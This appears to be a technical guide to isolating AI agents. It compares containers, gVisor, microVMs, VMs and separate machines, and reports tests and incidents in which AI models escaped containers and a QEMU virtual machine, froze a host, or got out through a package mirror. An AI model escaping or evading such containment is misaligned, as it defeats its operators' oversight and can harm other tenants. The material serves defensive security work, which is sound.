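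Firecracker also comes with a "jailer", a program that confines the monitor itself. According to Northflank, a hosting company, the jailer applies control groups, namespaces, seccomp filters and a restricted view of the filesystem. An attacker who takes over the monitor through a faulty device must therefore also break out of something like a tight container. The jailer doesn't help against a flaw in KVM, because KVM is part of the host kernel, and it protects only operators who use it. Safe multi-tenant use also depends on a well-configured Linux host, according to Firecracker's documentation.

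Extra devices and shared folders enlarge the host's attack surface. A virtual disk handles numbered blocks, and the guest does the complicated work of turning them into files. But with a shared folder, a program on the host has to handle file names, permissions and links that come from the guest.

#### Kata Containers

Kata Containers is an open-source runtime that puts each Kubernetes pod, a group of containers managed as a unit, inside a lightweight virtual machine. It runs ordinary container images. According to its threat model, Kata is designed to stop an untrusted workload from controlling the host, reading its information or tampering with it. The threat model covers only the layer that Kata adds, not traditional container security. Containers in the same pod still share the virtual machine's kernel, so hostile tenants should never share a pod.

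Kata works with several monitors, including Firecracker, QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, so what a team using Kata is trusting depends on which monitor it runs. According to a KVM Forum talk on Kata, the guest gets its files by default through virtio-fs, a shared filesystem. With virtio-fs, reading the README involves file-handling code on the host as well as the monitor. Kata's default runtime has been a new Rust version since July 2026, according to OpenInfra Foundation's *Kata Containers 4.0 Cements the Project's Role as the Open Source Standard* (2026).

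Google Cloud offers both gVisor sandboxes and Kata microVMs, and its documentation shows how defaults can matter as much as the boundary. The gVisor sandboxes can't read the metadata of the machine they run on, which may include credentials, but the microVMs can unless the operator adds a network rule to block it. The gVisor sandboxes don't support privileged containers, which are less dangerous in the microVMs because they get administrator powers only over the guest.

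#### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

In November 2026 AWS introduced Nitro Sandboxes, which give individual pods and other workloads their own virtual machines. Running a microVM on a rented cloud server normally means running one virtual machine inside another. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) explains that AWS instead places each sandbox beside the rented server. The server starts the sandbox and supplies its memory, processor time, and disk and network access. AWS's hypervisor, the software that divides up the physical machine, enforces the boundary between the server and the sandbox.

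The attacker therefore has to get past AWS's hypervisor, not the rented server's kernel. AWS has made that hypervisor small. Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, says it does little more than divide the processor and memory, while separate computers in the same enclosure handle virtual disks and networks. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, by Saidi, describes AWS's work on formal verification, which here means proving mathematically that the code keeping virtual machines apart has certain properties. Such a proof covers only the properties that the engineers stated, and a team would need to check whether the servers it rents use the verified component.

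InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) calls the sandboxes Firecracker microVMs. If they are, Firecracker's device code also handles the read. Each virtual processor supports at most five sandboxes.

AWS also promises in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* that customers' servers never share the processor's closest caches or run threads on the same set of cores. This closes off one family of side channels between AWS customers. A company that puts its own customers in sandboxes on a single server shouldn't assume the promise extends to them.

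### General-purpose virtual machines

In a general-purpose virtual machine, the file read follows the same route as in a microVM, but the monitor usually emulates far more hardware. QEMU can emulate old disk controllers, sound cards, graphics adapters and USB ports, and the guest can send requests to any that the operator has enabled.

A draft of QEMU's security document on the Kata Containers mailing list identifies these devices as the attack surface. It counts code execution inside QEMU as an escape, even if the attacker gets no further. gVisor's definition is less strict and treats taking over the Sentry as only half an escape. The stricter definition makes sense when nothing confines QEMU, because the attacker then has all the permissions of the account that runs it. Some installations do confine QEMU, so a team should check whether its own does.

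The same draft offers no security guarantee when QEMU is used for anything except virtualization. QEMU can also imitate a processor in software, which lets it run programs built for a different kind of chip. This looks like a virtual machine to the agent, but users "must not rely on" QEMU to contain the guest in this mode.

Other convenience features, such as shared folders, a shared clipboard and USB devices passed to the guest, weaken the boundary. Running several workloads in one virtual machine also weakens the isolation between them. Ordinary Docker containers on a Mac all share a single Linux virtual machine, so a program that escapes its container is still outside macOS but may reach the other containers. Apple's newer Containerization framework gives each container its own virtual machine.

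### A separate physical machine

On a separate machine, `cat` makes a system call to that machine's kernel, which reads the disk without going through a monitor or hypervisor. Code that takes over the kernel controls the whole computer, which is acceptable if nothing else of value is on it.

To get any further, the attacker has to use the network, storage or remote administration equipment that neighbours still share. A permanently connected network drive or an administrator's saved password can therefore undo most of the benefit.

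Wiping a machine's disk doesn't remove changes to its firmware, the software built into the hardware, so the firmware also needs attention when the machine passes to another user. On the servers that AWS rents out without a hypervisor, a security chip protects the firmware from unauthorised changes. Separate hardware also doesn't isolate the sessions that share it from each other, whether they run at the same time or one after the other. If a team runs all its agents on one spare laptop, it protects its other computers, but each agent may be able to read the previous one's files.

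### Is a virtual machine safer than gVisor?

gVisor's developers themselves call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", with cost as the drawback. The case for them rests on the processor, which stops the guest from touching host memory even if the attacker controls the guest kernel. The interface to the host can also be very small. A monitor with five devices deals mostly with disk blocks and network packets, whereas the Sentry has to reproduce about 200 system calls in all their detail.

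Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's magazine, reports on a panel where engineers from Ant Group, Google and NVIDIA also favoured virtual machines for agents. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA argued that anything shared is vulnerable. Janet Kuo of Google thought an agent that only summarises text may be fine in a standard container, but one that runs generated code or shell commands needs a separate kernel. Three of the four panellists work on Kata or sell systems built on it, so their preference is to be expected, but Kuo's distinction is useful whichever product a team prefers.

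gVisor's developers answer that virtualization hardware doesn't by itself make a system safer. They have three main reasons. Some device code runs inside the host kernel and can be more complicated than a simple system call. The monitor often runs without a sandbox of its own, so an attacker who takes it over may have free access to the host. And gVisor can use the same processor features to intercept system calls, which shows that the features alone don't determine how secure the result is. They compare it to claiming that a car is safe because of how its body is built.

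The argument is strong against a typical QEMU installation with many devices and no confinement, but weaker against Firecracker, which has few devices and a jailer. Both still use KVM in the host kernel, but gVisor doesn't completely avoid that kind of exposure either. Its sandboxed programs run directly on the processor, and the host has to respond when they trigger an error or an interrupt. gVisor's developers cite a past flaw of this kind that could be exploited without any particular system call and also affected the Xen hypervisor.

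On design alone, a jailed microVM with a few devices and no shared folders probably exposes less to an attacker than gVisor does, but a virtual machine with an unconfined monitor, many devices and a shared home folder may well expose more. A threat model that lists only "virtual machine" or "gVisor" omits the details that determine which exposes less.

### Giving a sandbox a GPU

An agent may need a GPU to train or test a model. Programs use a GPU by sending requests to its driver, a large piece of software that normally runs partly inside the host kernel. Code in a container with GPU access can send requests to that driver directly, so a flaw in the driver can give the code control of the host even if the seccomp filter and every other protection work perfectly.

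gVisor normally refuses to pass specialised device requests to the host, but a GPU is of no use without them. Its GPU support therefore has to let some requests through to the real driver. Google Cloud says that gVisor doesn't protect against every flaw in NVIDIA's driver, although it still protects the rest of the Linux kernel. Google also advises against letting several sandboxes take turns on one GPU, because the GPU isn't fully isolated between them.

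A virtual machine can avoid the host's driver by taking over the whole GPU. The guest then runs the driver itself, and a flaw there compromises only the guest. But the GPU can read and write the computer's memory without going through the main processor, so the host has to trust another piece of hardware, the IOMMU, to keep the GPU within the guest's memory. The host also has to trust the GPU's firmware, and the next tenant has to trust somebody to clear the GPU's memory.

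Firecracker, AWS Nitro Sandboxes and Google's microVMs don't pass GPUs through to the sandbox, but Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU can, and NVIDIA says its GPUs work fully with Kata 4.0. A team that needs a GPU may end up with a weaker sandbox than it planned, as METR does when it falls back on ordinary containers. If only one step of the job needs a GPU, it's often better to keep it outside the sandbox and let the agent submit that step to a separate service. That service then goes on the inventory of things the code can reach.

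### Protecting the guest from the host

A sandbox protects the host from the code inside. Confidential computing, which product descriptions often list alongside sandboxing, instead protects the code and data inside from the host and the people who run it.

The processor encrypts the guest's memory with keys that the host can't read. It also signs a record of the software that started in the guest, a step called attestation. An external key service checks the record and releases the keys to the data only if the software is what the data's owner expects. The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* adds a "potentially misbehaving host" to the usual list of attackers. The host's owner needn't be malicious, but the host runs a lot of software, and it's useful not to depend on all of it.

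Encrypted memory alone doesn't keep the README private, because the host still operates the disk and handles the file's contents before they reach the guest's memory. The guest also has to store the file in encrypted form and decrypt it after the read. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists storage and network security, flaws in applications, and attacks that make a service unavailable among the things that confidential containers don't cover.

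Confidential computing doesn't restrain an agent, and it can make supervision harder because the operator can no longer inspect the guest's memory for signs of trouble. Kaiser warned the panel against relying on what an agent's own sandbox reports about the agent, and Kuo recommended collecting logs from outside the sandbox.

Some teams want both kinds of protection. For example, a hospital might run an agent on patient records in a rented data centre. The data centre's owner doesn't trust the agent's code, and the hospital doesn't want the owner's staff to read the records. NVIDIA describes a third party, the AI model's owner, which fears that someone will copy the model. Confidential Containers, which builds on Kata, serves such cases by putting the pod in a virtual machine with encrypted memory.

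AWS's Nitro Sandboxes have an "isolated" mode, which protects the host and neighbouring workloads from the sandbox, and a "confidential" mode, which also protects the sandbox from the host's administrators. The older Nitro Enclaves mainly protect the guest. AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts* describes an enclave as a virtual machine whose memory the parent server's kernel and users can't access. An enclave has no external network connection or permanent storage, so it would suit a service that holds signing keys much better than an agent that has to install packages.

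A company that runs its own agents on its own servers, with its own data, usually trusts the host. It can leave confidential computing out of the threat model and record the reason under exclusions.

### Which design stops which breach

The table below rates each design against each breach class, assuming sensible settings and no GPU. "Weak" means one flaw in the host kernel is enough for a breach. "Medium" means one flaw is enough, but the attacker has to find it in a smaller or less exposed component. "Strong" means an attacker usually needs more than one flaw, or has no shared host to attack. "Settings" means the result depends mainly on limits, scheduling or clean-up the operator has to arrange. "No" marks a breach that no isolation design stops.

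| Breach | Operating-system policy | Container | Language runtime | gVisor | Jailed microVM | General-purpose virtual machine | Separate machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the host | Weak | Weak | Medium | Strong | Strong | Medium | Strong |
| Another tenant's data, through the shared machine | Weak | Weak | Medium | Strong | Strong | Medium | Strong |
| Test answers stored on the host | Weak | Weak | Medium | Strong | Strong | Medium | Strong |
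| Resource exhaustion | Settings | Settings | Settings | Settings | Settings | Settings | Strong |
| Side channels | Settings | Settings | Settings | Settings | Settings | Settings | Strong |
| Persistence between sessions | Settings | Settings | Settings | Settings | Settings | Settings | Settings |
| Another tenant's data, through a shared service | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Leak through a permitted connection | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
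| Misuse of a credential the agent holds | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harm to outsiders over a permitted route | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

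## How well each boundary has held and what it costs to run

The ratings above are based on how each design works. Published flaws and recent tests help check them, but don't provide failure rates. Stronger isolation also runs slower, uses more memory, and leads some developers not to use it.

### Published flaws and how quickly fixes arrived

In November 2025 the maintainers of runc, the program that usually starts containers for Docker and Kubernetes, disclosed three high-severity flaws. All three could allow a full breakout from a container, according to the advisory on Openwall's security mailing list (2025).

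To exploit these flaws, an attacker needed some control over how a container started. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, explains that the flaws depended on custom mounts, which attach extra files or folders to a container. The mounts could also come from a Dockerfile, the instructions for building a container image. Code inside a container that somebody else had configured therefore had no direct way to exploit the flaws. But in the pull request example, the stranger could edit the project's Dockerfile, and an agent that built the image would then start containers with the stranger's mounts.

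Fixes arrived quickly. Vendors received a private warning on 16 October, Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) announced corrected packages on 4 November, and the public advisory followed on 5 November. Ubuntu users who installed updates promptly had little to fear from anyone who learned of the flaws from the advisory. However, one of the three flaws existed because an earlier fix, for a flaw catalogued in 2019, was incomplete. Operators who had applied that fix reasonably thought the problem was closed, but it remained open for about six years.

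Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 test in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber defeated an ordinary QEMU virtual machine three times but did not escape from Firecracker. In the first QEMU defeat, the model froze the host but did not complete an escape.

The host ran Debian 12, an older release of Linux that still receives security updates but otherwise changes slowly. After the first round, the tester installed the newest kernel that Debian 12 offered. Debian's package for the virtual machine's networking still lacked a published security fix. It also lacked a second correction that had no CVE number. For the last round, the tester built QEMU and the networking library from their latest source code, and the model went looking for flaws that nobody had reported. Trail of Bits lists eight flaws from that round, including some the model found but did not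 need:

| Component | Flaws listed | Still unfixed when Trail of Bits published | Fixed by the developers but missing from Debian 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU | 3 | 2 | None listed |
| Networking library | 2 | 2 | None listed |
| KVM | 2 | 0 | At least 1 |
| The host's print server | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The print server was running on the host, where the guest could reach it over the network, and had nothing to do with virtualization. A separate security policy on the host kept the model from using the flaw in that server to achieve its goal.

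The KVM fix was missing from Debian because its developers had not recognised the bug as a security problem. Maintainers of older releases usually copy in only the security fixes, so they can easily miss one that nobody has labelled. Attackers can still read it because open-source projects publish every change, and a capable model can work out from the recent changes what an older version lacks. This is level 2 on the attacker scale because the flaw is public, but a scanner that looks for CVE numbers would not warn the operator.

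Trail of Bits now considers a distribution with rapid updates a requirement. For a virtual machine, the host software needs those updates most, and updating the guest does not strengthen the boundary. Supporting services, such as the package mirror in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, also need rapid updates.

### Why flaw counts and bounties mislead

The designs are hard to rank by CVE count, mainly because projects follow different rules about what to record. The gVisor project doesn't normally count flaws that depend on an attacker's own configuration, so it might never have given CVE entries to the three runc flaws, which needed custom mounts. A short list of gVisor CVEs would partly reflect that policy.

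A count of reported vulnerabilities depends partly on how hard people have looked for them. The Linux kernel has far more code than any sandbox project and far more researchers studying it, and both increase the number of reports. Security fixes that aren't labelled as such, like the one in KVM, are never counted. A single counted vulnerability can be enough to escape a container but only half of what is needed to escape gVisor.

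Attack surface size is a better guide. MITRE's *MID 015*, written for designers of embedded devices, notes that operating-system kernels typically have a larger attack surface than hypervisors, and that people therefore generally consider containers the weaker isolation.

Bounties are rewards software companies pay researchers for reporting flaws. If a company offers much more for a hypervisor escape than for a kernel escape, it probably expects the hypervisor escape to be harder to find or more damaging. But the amount also depends on the company's budget and how badly it wants reports. A large unclaimed reward may mean the boundary is strong, or that people who can break it earn more elsewhere. Bounties also reflect the price of human specialists' work, but an attacker may now pay for model time instead.

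*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deliberately weakened containers and reports that many of the original runs cost about $1 each in model use. At that price, an attacker can afford hundreds of attempts. The figure doesn't measure the cost of finding a new flaw in a well-configured system, which is what a bounty pays for.

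### What the tests with AI attackers leave open

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute built 18 container tasks with planted weaknesses. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, escaped at least once on every task.

Every task contained a weakness with a known exploit, so the benchmark measures whether a model can find and use a weakness that is present. It does not measure how often real containers have one. The models were also instructed to escape, had administrator access inside the container in most tasks, and were not monitored. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading the results as the likelihood of a compromise in a defended production system.

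The results apply most directly to teams with loose settings. Some of the planted weaknesses were ordinary mistakes, such as running a container in privileged mode or giving it a writable host folder. Marchand and colleagues say these mistakes occur in developer tools and hastily built agent prototypes. During development, they found default login credentials in the virtual machines around their own containers and had to replace them. A busy product team could easily make the same mistake, since even people writing a benchmark about escapes did.

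The benchmark also went out of date quickly. In the original runs, no model solved any task in the two hardest of five difficulty grades. Within two months of publication, Mythos Preview had solved every task in those two grades at least once. Part of the gain may come from a higher token limit, because the later runs allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, up from 2.5 million.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, typically because the model had broken it during an attack. Sandboxes also crash for reasons unrelated to attacks, but an alert for unexplained crashes takes little effort to set up and would have let the operator catch all 14.

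The benchmark ran each container inside a virtual machine, which still confined any model that escaped the container, but it did not test the virtual machine itself as a boundary. The Trail of Bits test covers virtual machines, but only on one host, whose owner had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The model detected this and tried to exploit those flaws, but the method was too unreliable. The model also started outside the virtual machine, with a connection into it, so it could learn more about the host than a confined agent normally could.

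The completed escape from QEMU is enough to refute the claim that an ordinary virtual machine will contain such a model. The model's failure to escape from Firecracker does not establish that Firecracker will hold, and Trail of Bits says the model might have succeeded with more time. The model did freeze the host, using kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed. By gVisor's definitions this is a HostDoS, and on a shared server it would have stopped every other customer's work.

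### The UK cyber security centre's advice

According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the separation a kernel enforces between ordinary containers is generally not enough on its own. It recommends a hypervisor as "a bare minimum", with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and privileges that the program doesn't need.

This advice predates the recent incidents. LexisNexis (2024) dates the NCSC's guidance on using containers securely to 2 February 2024, and Marchand and colleagues also cite a document from 2022. The NCSC's reasons therefore did not depend on AI agents that can find new flaws, and those agents strengthen its position.

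Read literally, the NCSC's recommendation would rule out gVisor on a physical server with no hypervisor. But gVisor isn't a standard container runtime, and its user-space kernel removes much of the exposure that concerned the NCSC. Many gVisor installations run on rented cloud servers that are virtual machines. The hypervisor there separates one cloud customer from another, but only gVisor separates the sandboxes that one company runs on the same server.

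The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants agents always to run in sandboxes. The advice describes four levels of compute isolation, from no isolation, where the agent runs beside other workloads, to dedicated hardware. A second scale covers the network, and its highest level combines a locally hosted model with no outside connection.

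Organisations still need a threat model alongside these scales. Turner reports that they should decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they can accept before choosing controls. The NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls themselves, so it encourages layered isolation and regular configuration checks. It considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded beforehand, the most robust approach for the riskiest work. Infosecurity Magazine adds that organisations should separate the agent's execution from its supporting infrastructure and from the model service where they can. OpenAI learned the same lesson from its package mirror. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance that will replace this advice.

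### The attacker level each design can withstand

The table below gives the highest attacker level a team can reasonably assume each design will withstand. It covers attempts to take control of the host or neighbouring sandboxes, and assumes sensible settings and no GPU. "Patched" means the host has the current fixes from the software's own developers. A host with every update from a distribution that is slow to release fixes may not qualify.

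| Design | Highest level on a patched host | How firm the judgement is |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system policy | 2 | Firm; one new flaw in the host kernel is enough to escape |
| Container | 2 | Firm, for the same reason |
| Language runtime | 2 | Tentative; it rests on the design alone |
| General-purpose virtual machine | 2 | Fairly firm; a model found new flaws and escaped from one |
| gVisor | 3, for short sessions | Moderate; an attacker normally needs two separate flaws |
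| Jailed microVM | 3, for short sessions | Tentative; it rests on the design and one test of limited length |
| Separate physical machine | 3, and 4 if its neighbours share no network, storage or administration | Fairly firm for the host; the network needs its own assessment |

Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock, agree with the first row. Although they have reason to promote their own tool, which is built on operating-system rules, they write that a microVM "remains the right answer" for hostile code from several tenants.

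A general-purpose virtual machine gets level 2 because the model in the Trail of Bits test worked largely unattended for about 12 hours at a stretch, and someone who rents such a model needs little skill. Some people will find this rating harsh, since most human attackers would still struggle to escape from one, and level 3 would have been fair before 2026. A stripped-down QEMU with few devices and a confined monitor might deserve a higher level, but removing features is not sufficient by itself, because the tester had already removed unneeded ones before the last escape.

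The ratings for gVisor and microVMs depend on "short sessions" because they assume that an attacker gets a limited number of attempts and starts over each time. A team should not rely on any shared-host design alone against a level 4 attacker.

### Start-up time and running speed

Most published speed comparisons come from people who built one of the products. Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock and Docker on a modest six-core computer (AMD Ryzen 5 5500U, 8 GB of memory, Linux 6.18). They measured start-up by timing a program that prints one line, and throughput by running Redis, an in-memory database, with 50 clients sending 100,000 requests.

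| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start and finish a tiny program | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times the unsandboxed time |
| Round trip for a small network message | 0.020 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.019 ms |

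Sandlock's network delay in the last row applies when its supervisor has to check each message. If the policy depends only on port numbers, the kernel enforces it without extra delay. The supervisor's check adds only 0.035 ms, while a call to a language model takes 0.1 to 10 seconds.

Docker's start-up time of roughly a quarter of a second matters if the harness creates a new container for every command. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute would then spend about 8 seconds of each minute waiting for containers, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for Sandlock. If the harness keeps one container for the whole session, the agent waits only once. A team should find out how often its harness creates a sandbox before it gives up much for fast start-up.

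Wang and Zheng also list start-up times of about 100 ms for Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor, but they did not include either system in their experiments. The paper that introduced Firecracker is from 2020, so its performance figures are best treated as historical. A team that needs a current start-up time can measure it with its own image on its own servers in an afternoon.

#### A slowdown that virtualization did not cause

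METR reports that the Kata microVMs in its evaluation system, when given half a processor, could start about 35 programs a second in a one-after-another loop under the stricter "lockdown" network setting, and about 410 under the "open" setting. At those rates, a build script that starts 5,000 small programs in sequence would take nearly two and a half minutes under "lockdown" and 12 seconds under "open".

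Both figures come from inside a Kata virtual machine, so virtualization can't explain the difference. Under lockdown, but not under open, each program has to wait until the system has recorded that it started.

Results for parallel work support this explanation. Eight loops running at once started about 190 programs a second under lockdown and 360 under open, and with 64 loops there was no difference. Programs that start together can wait at the same time, so the processor stays busy. A team with slow builds could recover much of the lost time by running steps in parallel. Turning off the recording would be faster still, but the team would lose its log of every program the agent ran, which it may need after an incident.

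File access also adds overhead. METR says the first Kata sandbox on a new machine can take a few minutes to start if its image is large, because the system copies the image onto the virtual machine's own disk. Later sandboxes start normally. When Sandlock makes file changes reversible, its supervisor handles each file operation, although an optional filesystem avoids that step. The Redis figures don't include any of this overhead because the test keeps its data in memory.

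### Memory and price

An ordinary container can use spare memory from the host and release it afterwards, unless the operator sets a limit. Virtual machines are usually less flexible. In METR's system, a program in a Nitro Sandbox can't exceed its assigned memory and processor time, even briefly. If nobody specifies an amount, it usually gets 2 GiB of memory and half a processor. A Kata sandbox gets 2 GiB of memory and one virtual processor by default.

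These amounts are reservations, not virtualization overhead, but they determine how many sandboxes fit on a server. Suppose an agent's programs use 0.5 GiB on average and occasionally peak at 2 GiB. A server with 64 GiB available can hold 32 virtual machines with fixed allocations of 2 GiB. It might hold 100 containers if they don't all peak together. If the server costs $1.60 an hour, a virtual machine costs 5 cents an hour and a container 1.6 cents.

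Whether this matters depends on the team's other costs. Marchand and colleagues' runs cost around $1 each in model use, many times the 5 cents an hour in this example. For a busy agent, the model will probably make up most of the bill. Sandboxes can cost more than the model when a service keeps thousands of them open for inactive users. Closing idle sandboxes, or creating them only when the agent first needs one, saves money without weakening the boundary.

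Kata's limits can also end a session. METR's system terminates a Kata virtual machine if its memory use exceeds the limit, and the total includes the host's cache for the machine's disk. Each machine can also transfer only about 8 GiB of data in and out over its lifetime. An agent that downloads large datasets could hit that limit partway through, and the team would have to pay for a second run.

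### Programs that stop working

METR says that most tasks run unchanged in its strict mode. The exceptions tend to be programs that need unusual help from the kernel:

| What fails | Where | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Building a sandbox inside the sandbox | Nitro Sandboxes | Users of Bubblewrap and of Chromium, the browser engine |
| Running 32-bit programs | Kata, and Nitro unless the operator enables them | Users of old software |
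| The fast file interface io_uring | Nitro, and Kata's stricter network settings | A few databases and language runtimes |
| Attaching a debugger to a program that is already running | Nitro Sandboxes | Developers investigating a stuck server |
| Creating device files | Kata | Images that create them on start-up |

Several of these failures come from configuration rather than virtualization. For example, an operator can turn 32-bit support back on for Nitro Sandboxes, which METR notes slightly weakens the guest's own restrictions.

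Workarounds should also be checked for security risks. Chromium can run in a Nitro Sandbox if the user turns off the browser's internal sandbox. The virtual machine still protects the host, but there is one less barrier between a malicious web page and the agent's files. METR suggests running such tasks on gVisor instead, where Chromium can keep its internal sandbox on. A virtual machine is therefore not always safer for an agent that browses the web.

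gVisor has compatibility problems of a different kind, because its user-space kernel has to imitate Linux. Wang and Zheng say that this affects build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. They ran Python, Node, make and pytest under Sandlock without changes once they had given each tool access to its temporary folders. That is a short list, and they leave a systematic study for later. Sandlock also needs Linux 6.12 or newer, which rules out many older servers.

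A program that is incompatible with a sandbox's controls may end up running with weaker isolation than the team intended. METR's strict mode won't start a task if it can't apply one of its controls, and the error message shows which setting was responsible. This prevents a silent downgrade, but someone who needs the result may rerun the task in the standard mode, which usually means an ordinary container. To reduce this risk, METR lets evaluators keep strict mode as the default for a set of tasks and make exceptions for particular ones, such as allowing internet access for a single task. A task in the set can raise the isolation level but not lower it.

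### Friction as a security cost

A sandbox that developers avoid gives them no protection. In Prasakis's informal survey, 35 of 68 people who used coding agents had never run one in a sandbox, and another 7 had stopped using sandboxes. The respondents were mostly engineers, and a third of them worked in security, so adoption among other users may well be lower.

The reasons people gave suggest that speed is a small part of the problem. Of those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 disliked setting up their tools and logins again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

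A weaker sandbox can protect more developers than a stronger one if it is easier to use. Suppose a company has 100 developers, and 40 of them would use a microVM while 90 would accept the operating-system rules built into their coding agent. Either sandbox would stop a mistaken command from deleting files outside the project, so the operating-system rules would protect 50 more people. If the company expects attacks that exploit new kernel flaws, those rules are inadequate however many people use them, and it should work on making the microVM easier to use.

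Prasakis compared SideKernel, his microVM sandbox for Macs, with four other microVM products on 23 everyday tasks, such as pasting text or keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each supported 19 tasks, and the other three supported 12. Prasakis also wrote the tests and scored only whether a feature existed, so the comparison provides little evidence of how pleasant the products are to use. Still, it shows that two sandboxes with the same kind of boundary can differ greatly in how much work they create.

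SideKernel is convenient partly because its boundary has openings. It automatically gives the agent read and write access to the current folder, so a mistaken command can destroy everything in it. It also makes any network port the agent opens available on the Mac, and Prasakis accepts the risk that a hostile agent could offer a malicious service there. Its network control can block everything except the model's own service, but it can't allow individual addresses, so a developer who needs one package site has to open access to the whole internet.

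## Choose the isolation from the written threat model

Once the form is complete, a team can work out which isolation it needs in six steps:

1. Remove any reach that the task doesn't need.
2. Set aside the breaches that isolation can't affect, and assign each of them another control.
3. Take the highest attacker level and the highest consequence grade among the breaches that remain.
4. Look up the minimum boundary for that level and grade.
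5. Check what the boundary costs and whether the agent's programs run inside it.
6. Record the risk that remains and who accepts it.

This order is worth keeping because each step can change the answer to the next. A team that starts at step 4 may pay for a strong sandbox to protect things the agent never needed.

### From the form to a level and a grade

Suppose a company wants an agent to answer customers' support emails. The agent reads each message, writes short Python scripts to examine any attached log files, and looks up the customer's account. In the first design, it has open internet access and a database token that can change any customer's record. Many sessions run at once on the same servers.

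NVIDIA's three required controls are a good checklist for step 1. The company notices that the agent doesn't need the internet to read a log file, so it closes the connection. It also replaces the token with a proxy outside the sandbox that returns only the account of the customer who wrote the email. These changes remove the two worst outcomes in the design, neither of which a virtual machine would have prevented.

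Step 2 deals with the harm the agent can still do through permitted means. The agent might quote a confidential staff note in its reply, or promise a refund that the company doesn't owe, so the company has the proxy leave out staff notes and has a person approve every refund. If these breaches stayed on the list, their grades could lead the company to choose a stronger sandbox that would still let the same email through.

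Controls for such breaches often have to check what a request does as well as where it goes. In the Cowork leak described earlier, files went to an outsider's account through a service the product had to contact. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token, so a request with an attacker's key fails even though its destination is approved. For agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, Podala Narasimha proposes a rule in the cluster's own interface that rejects any agent's request to delete a program or reduce it to zero copies. The rule still works if someone steals the agent's token and contacts the cluster directly.

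The one serious breach left at step 3 is a script that escapes to the server and reads other customers' email. Anyone can write to the support address and attach a file, so the attacker level is 2. Harm to other customers is grade 3.

Sometimes the highest level and the highest grade come from different breaches. For example, a hostile stranger might only be able to fill up a disk, while only an employee's mistake could damage production. Combining the two then overstates the risk. This errs on the safe side, but if the resulting isolation is expensive, the team can look up each breach separately and use the strictest result.

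### The minimum boundary for each level and grade

| Attacker level | Grade 1 or 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Operating-system policy or container | Separate kernel | Separate kernel |
| 2 | Separate kernel | Separate kernel | Separate kernel |
| 3 | Minimal microVM with an independent network boundary | Minimal microVM with an independent network boundary | Minimal microVM with an independent network boundary |
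| 4 | Minimal microVM with an independent network boundary, rebuilt for every session | Dedicated machines | Dedicated machines without shared services, or don't run the work |

"Separate kernel" means gVisor or a microVM. A minimal microVM has few emulated devices, no shared folders and a confined monitor. A network boundary is independent if code that escapes to the host can't change its rules, for example because separate equipment enforces them. The support agent, at level 2 and grade 3, needs a separate kernel.

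#### Levels 0 and 1 with grades 1 and 2

Code at these levels does only what its settings allow, and an operating-system policy can enforce good settings as well as a virtual machine can. The choice of permitted folders and addresses matters more than the choice between the two. A container also works if it avoids the common misconfigurations that models exploited in UK AISI's tests. Any damage is limited to one user, who is often the person who chose the sandbox.

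#### Level 2 or grade 3

An operating-system policy or a container can withstand level 2 on a fully patched host. The table sets a higher minimum because few hosts stay fully patched, as the runc and Debian 12 cases showed. A team that installs fixes within days and has only disposable data at stake could reasonably keep a container at level 2 and write down why. An ordinary virtual machine also counts as a separate kernel at level 2 if patches are installed promptly.

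Grade 3 requires a separate kernel even at levels 0 and 1, because the team may have set the level too low and other customers would bear the harm. Models have occasionally found and used flaws that nobody pointed them to. But the public reports of this cover individual cases and include no escape rate for ordinary work with trusted input, so the requirement is mostly a precaution.

If the worst case at grade 4 is catastrophic and irreversible, the model's level depends on its capability. A leading model is then at level 3 or above, in the lower rows of the table.

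#### Level 3

An attacker who knows of a new flaw may defeat any single component, so the table combines two boundaries. Code that escapes from the microVM still has to get past network rules it doesn't control. In OpenAI's July incident, such rules stopped one agent's direct connection, but the agent got out through the package mirror.

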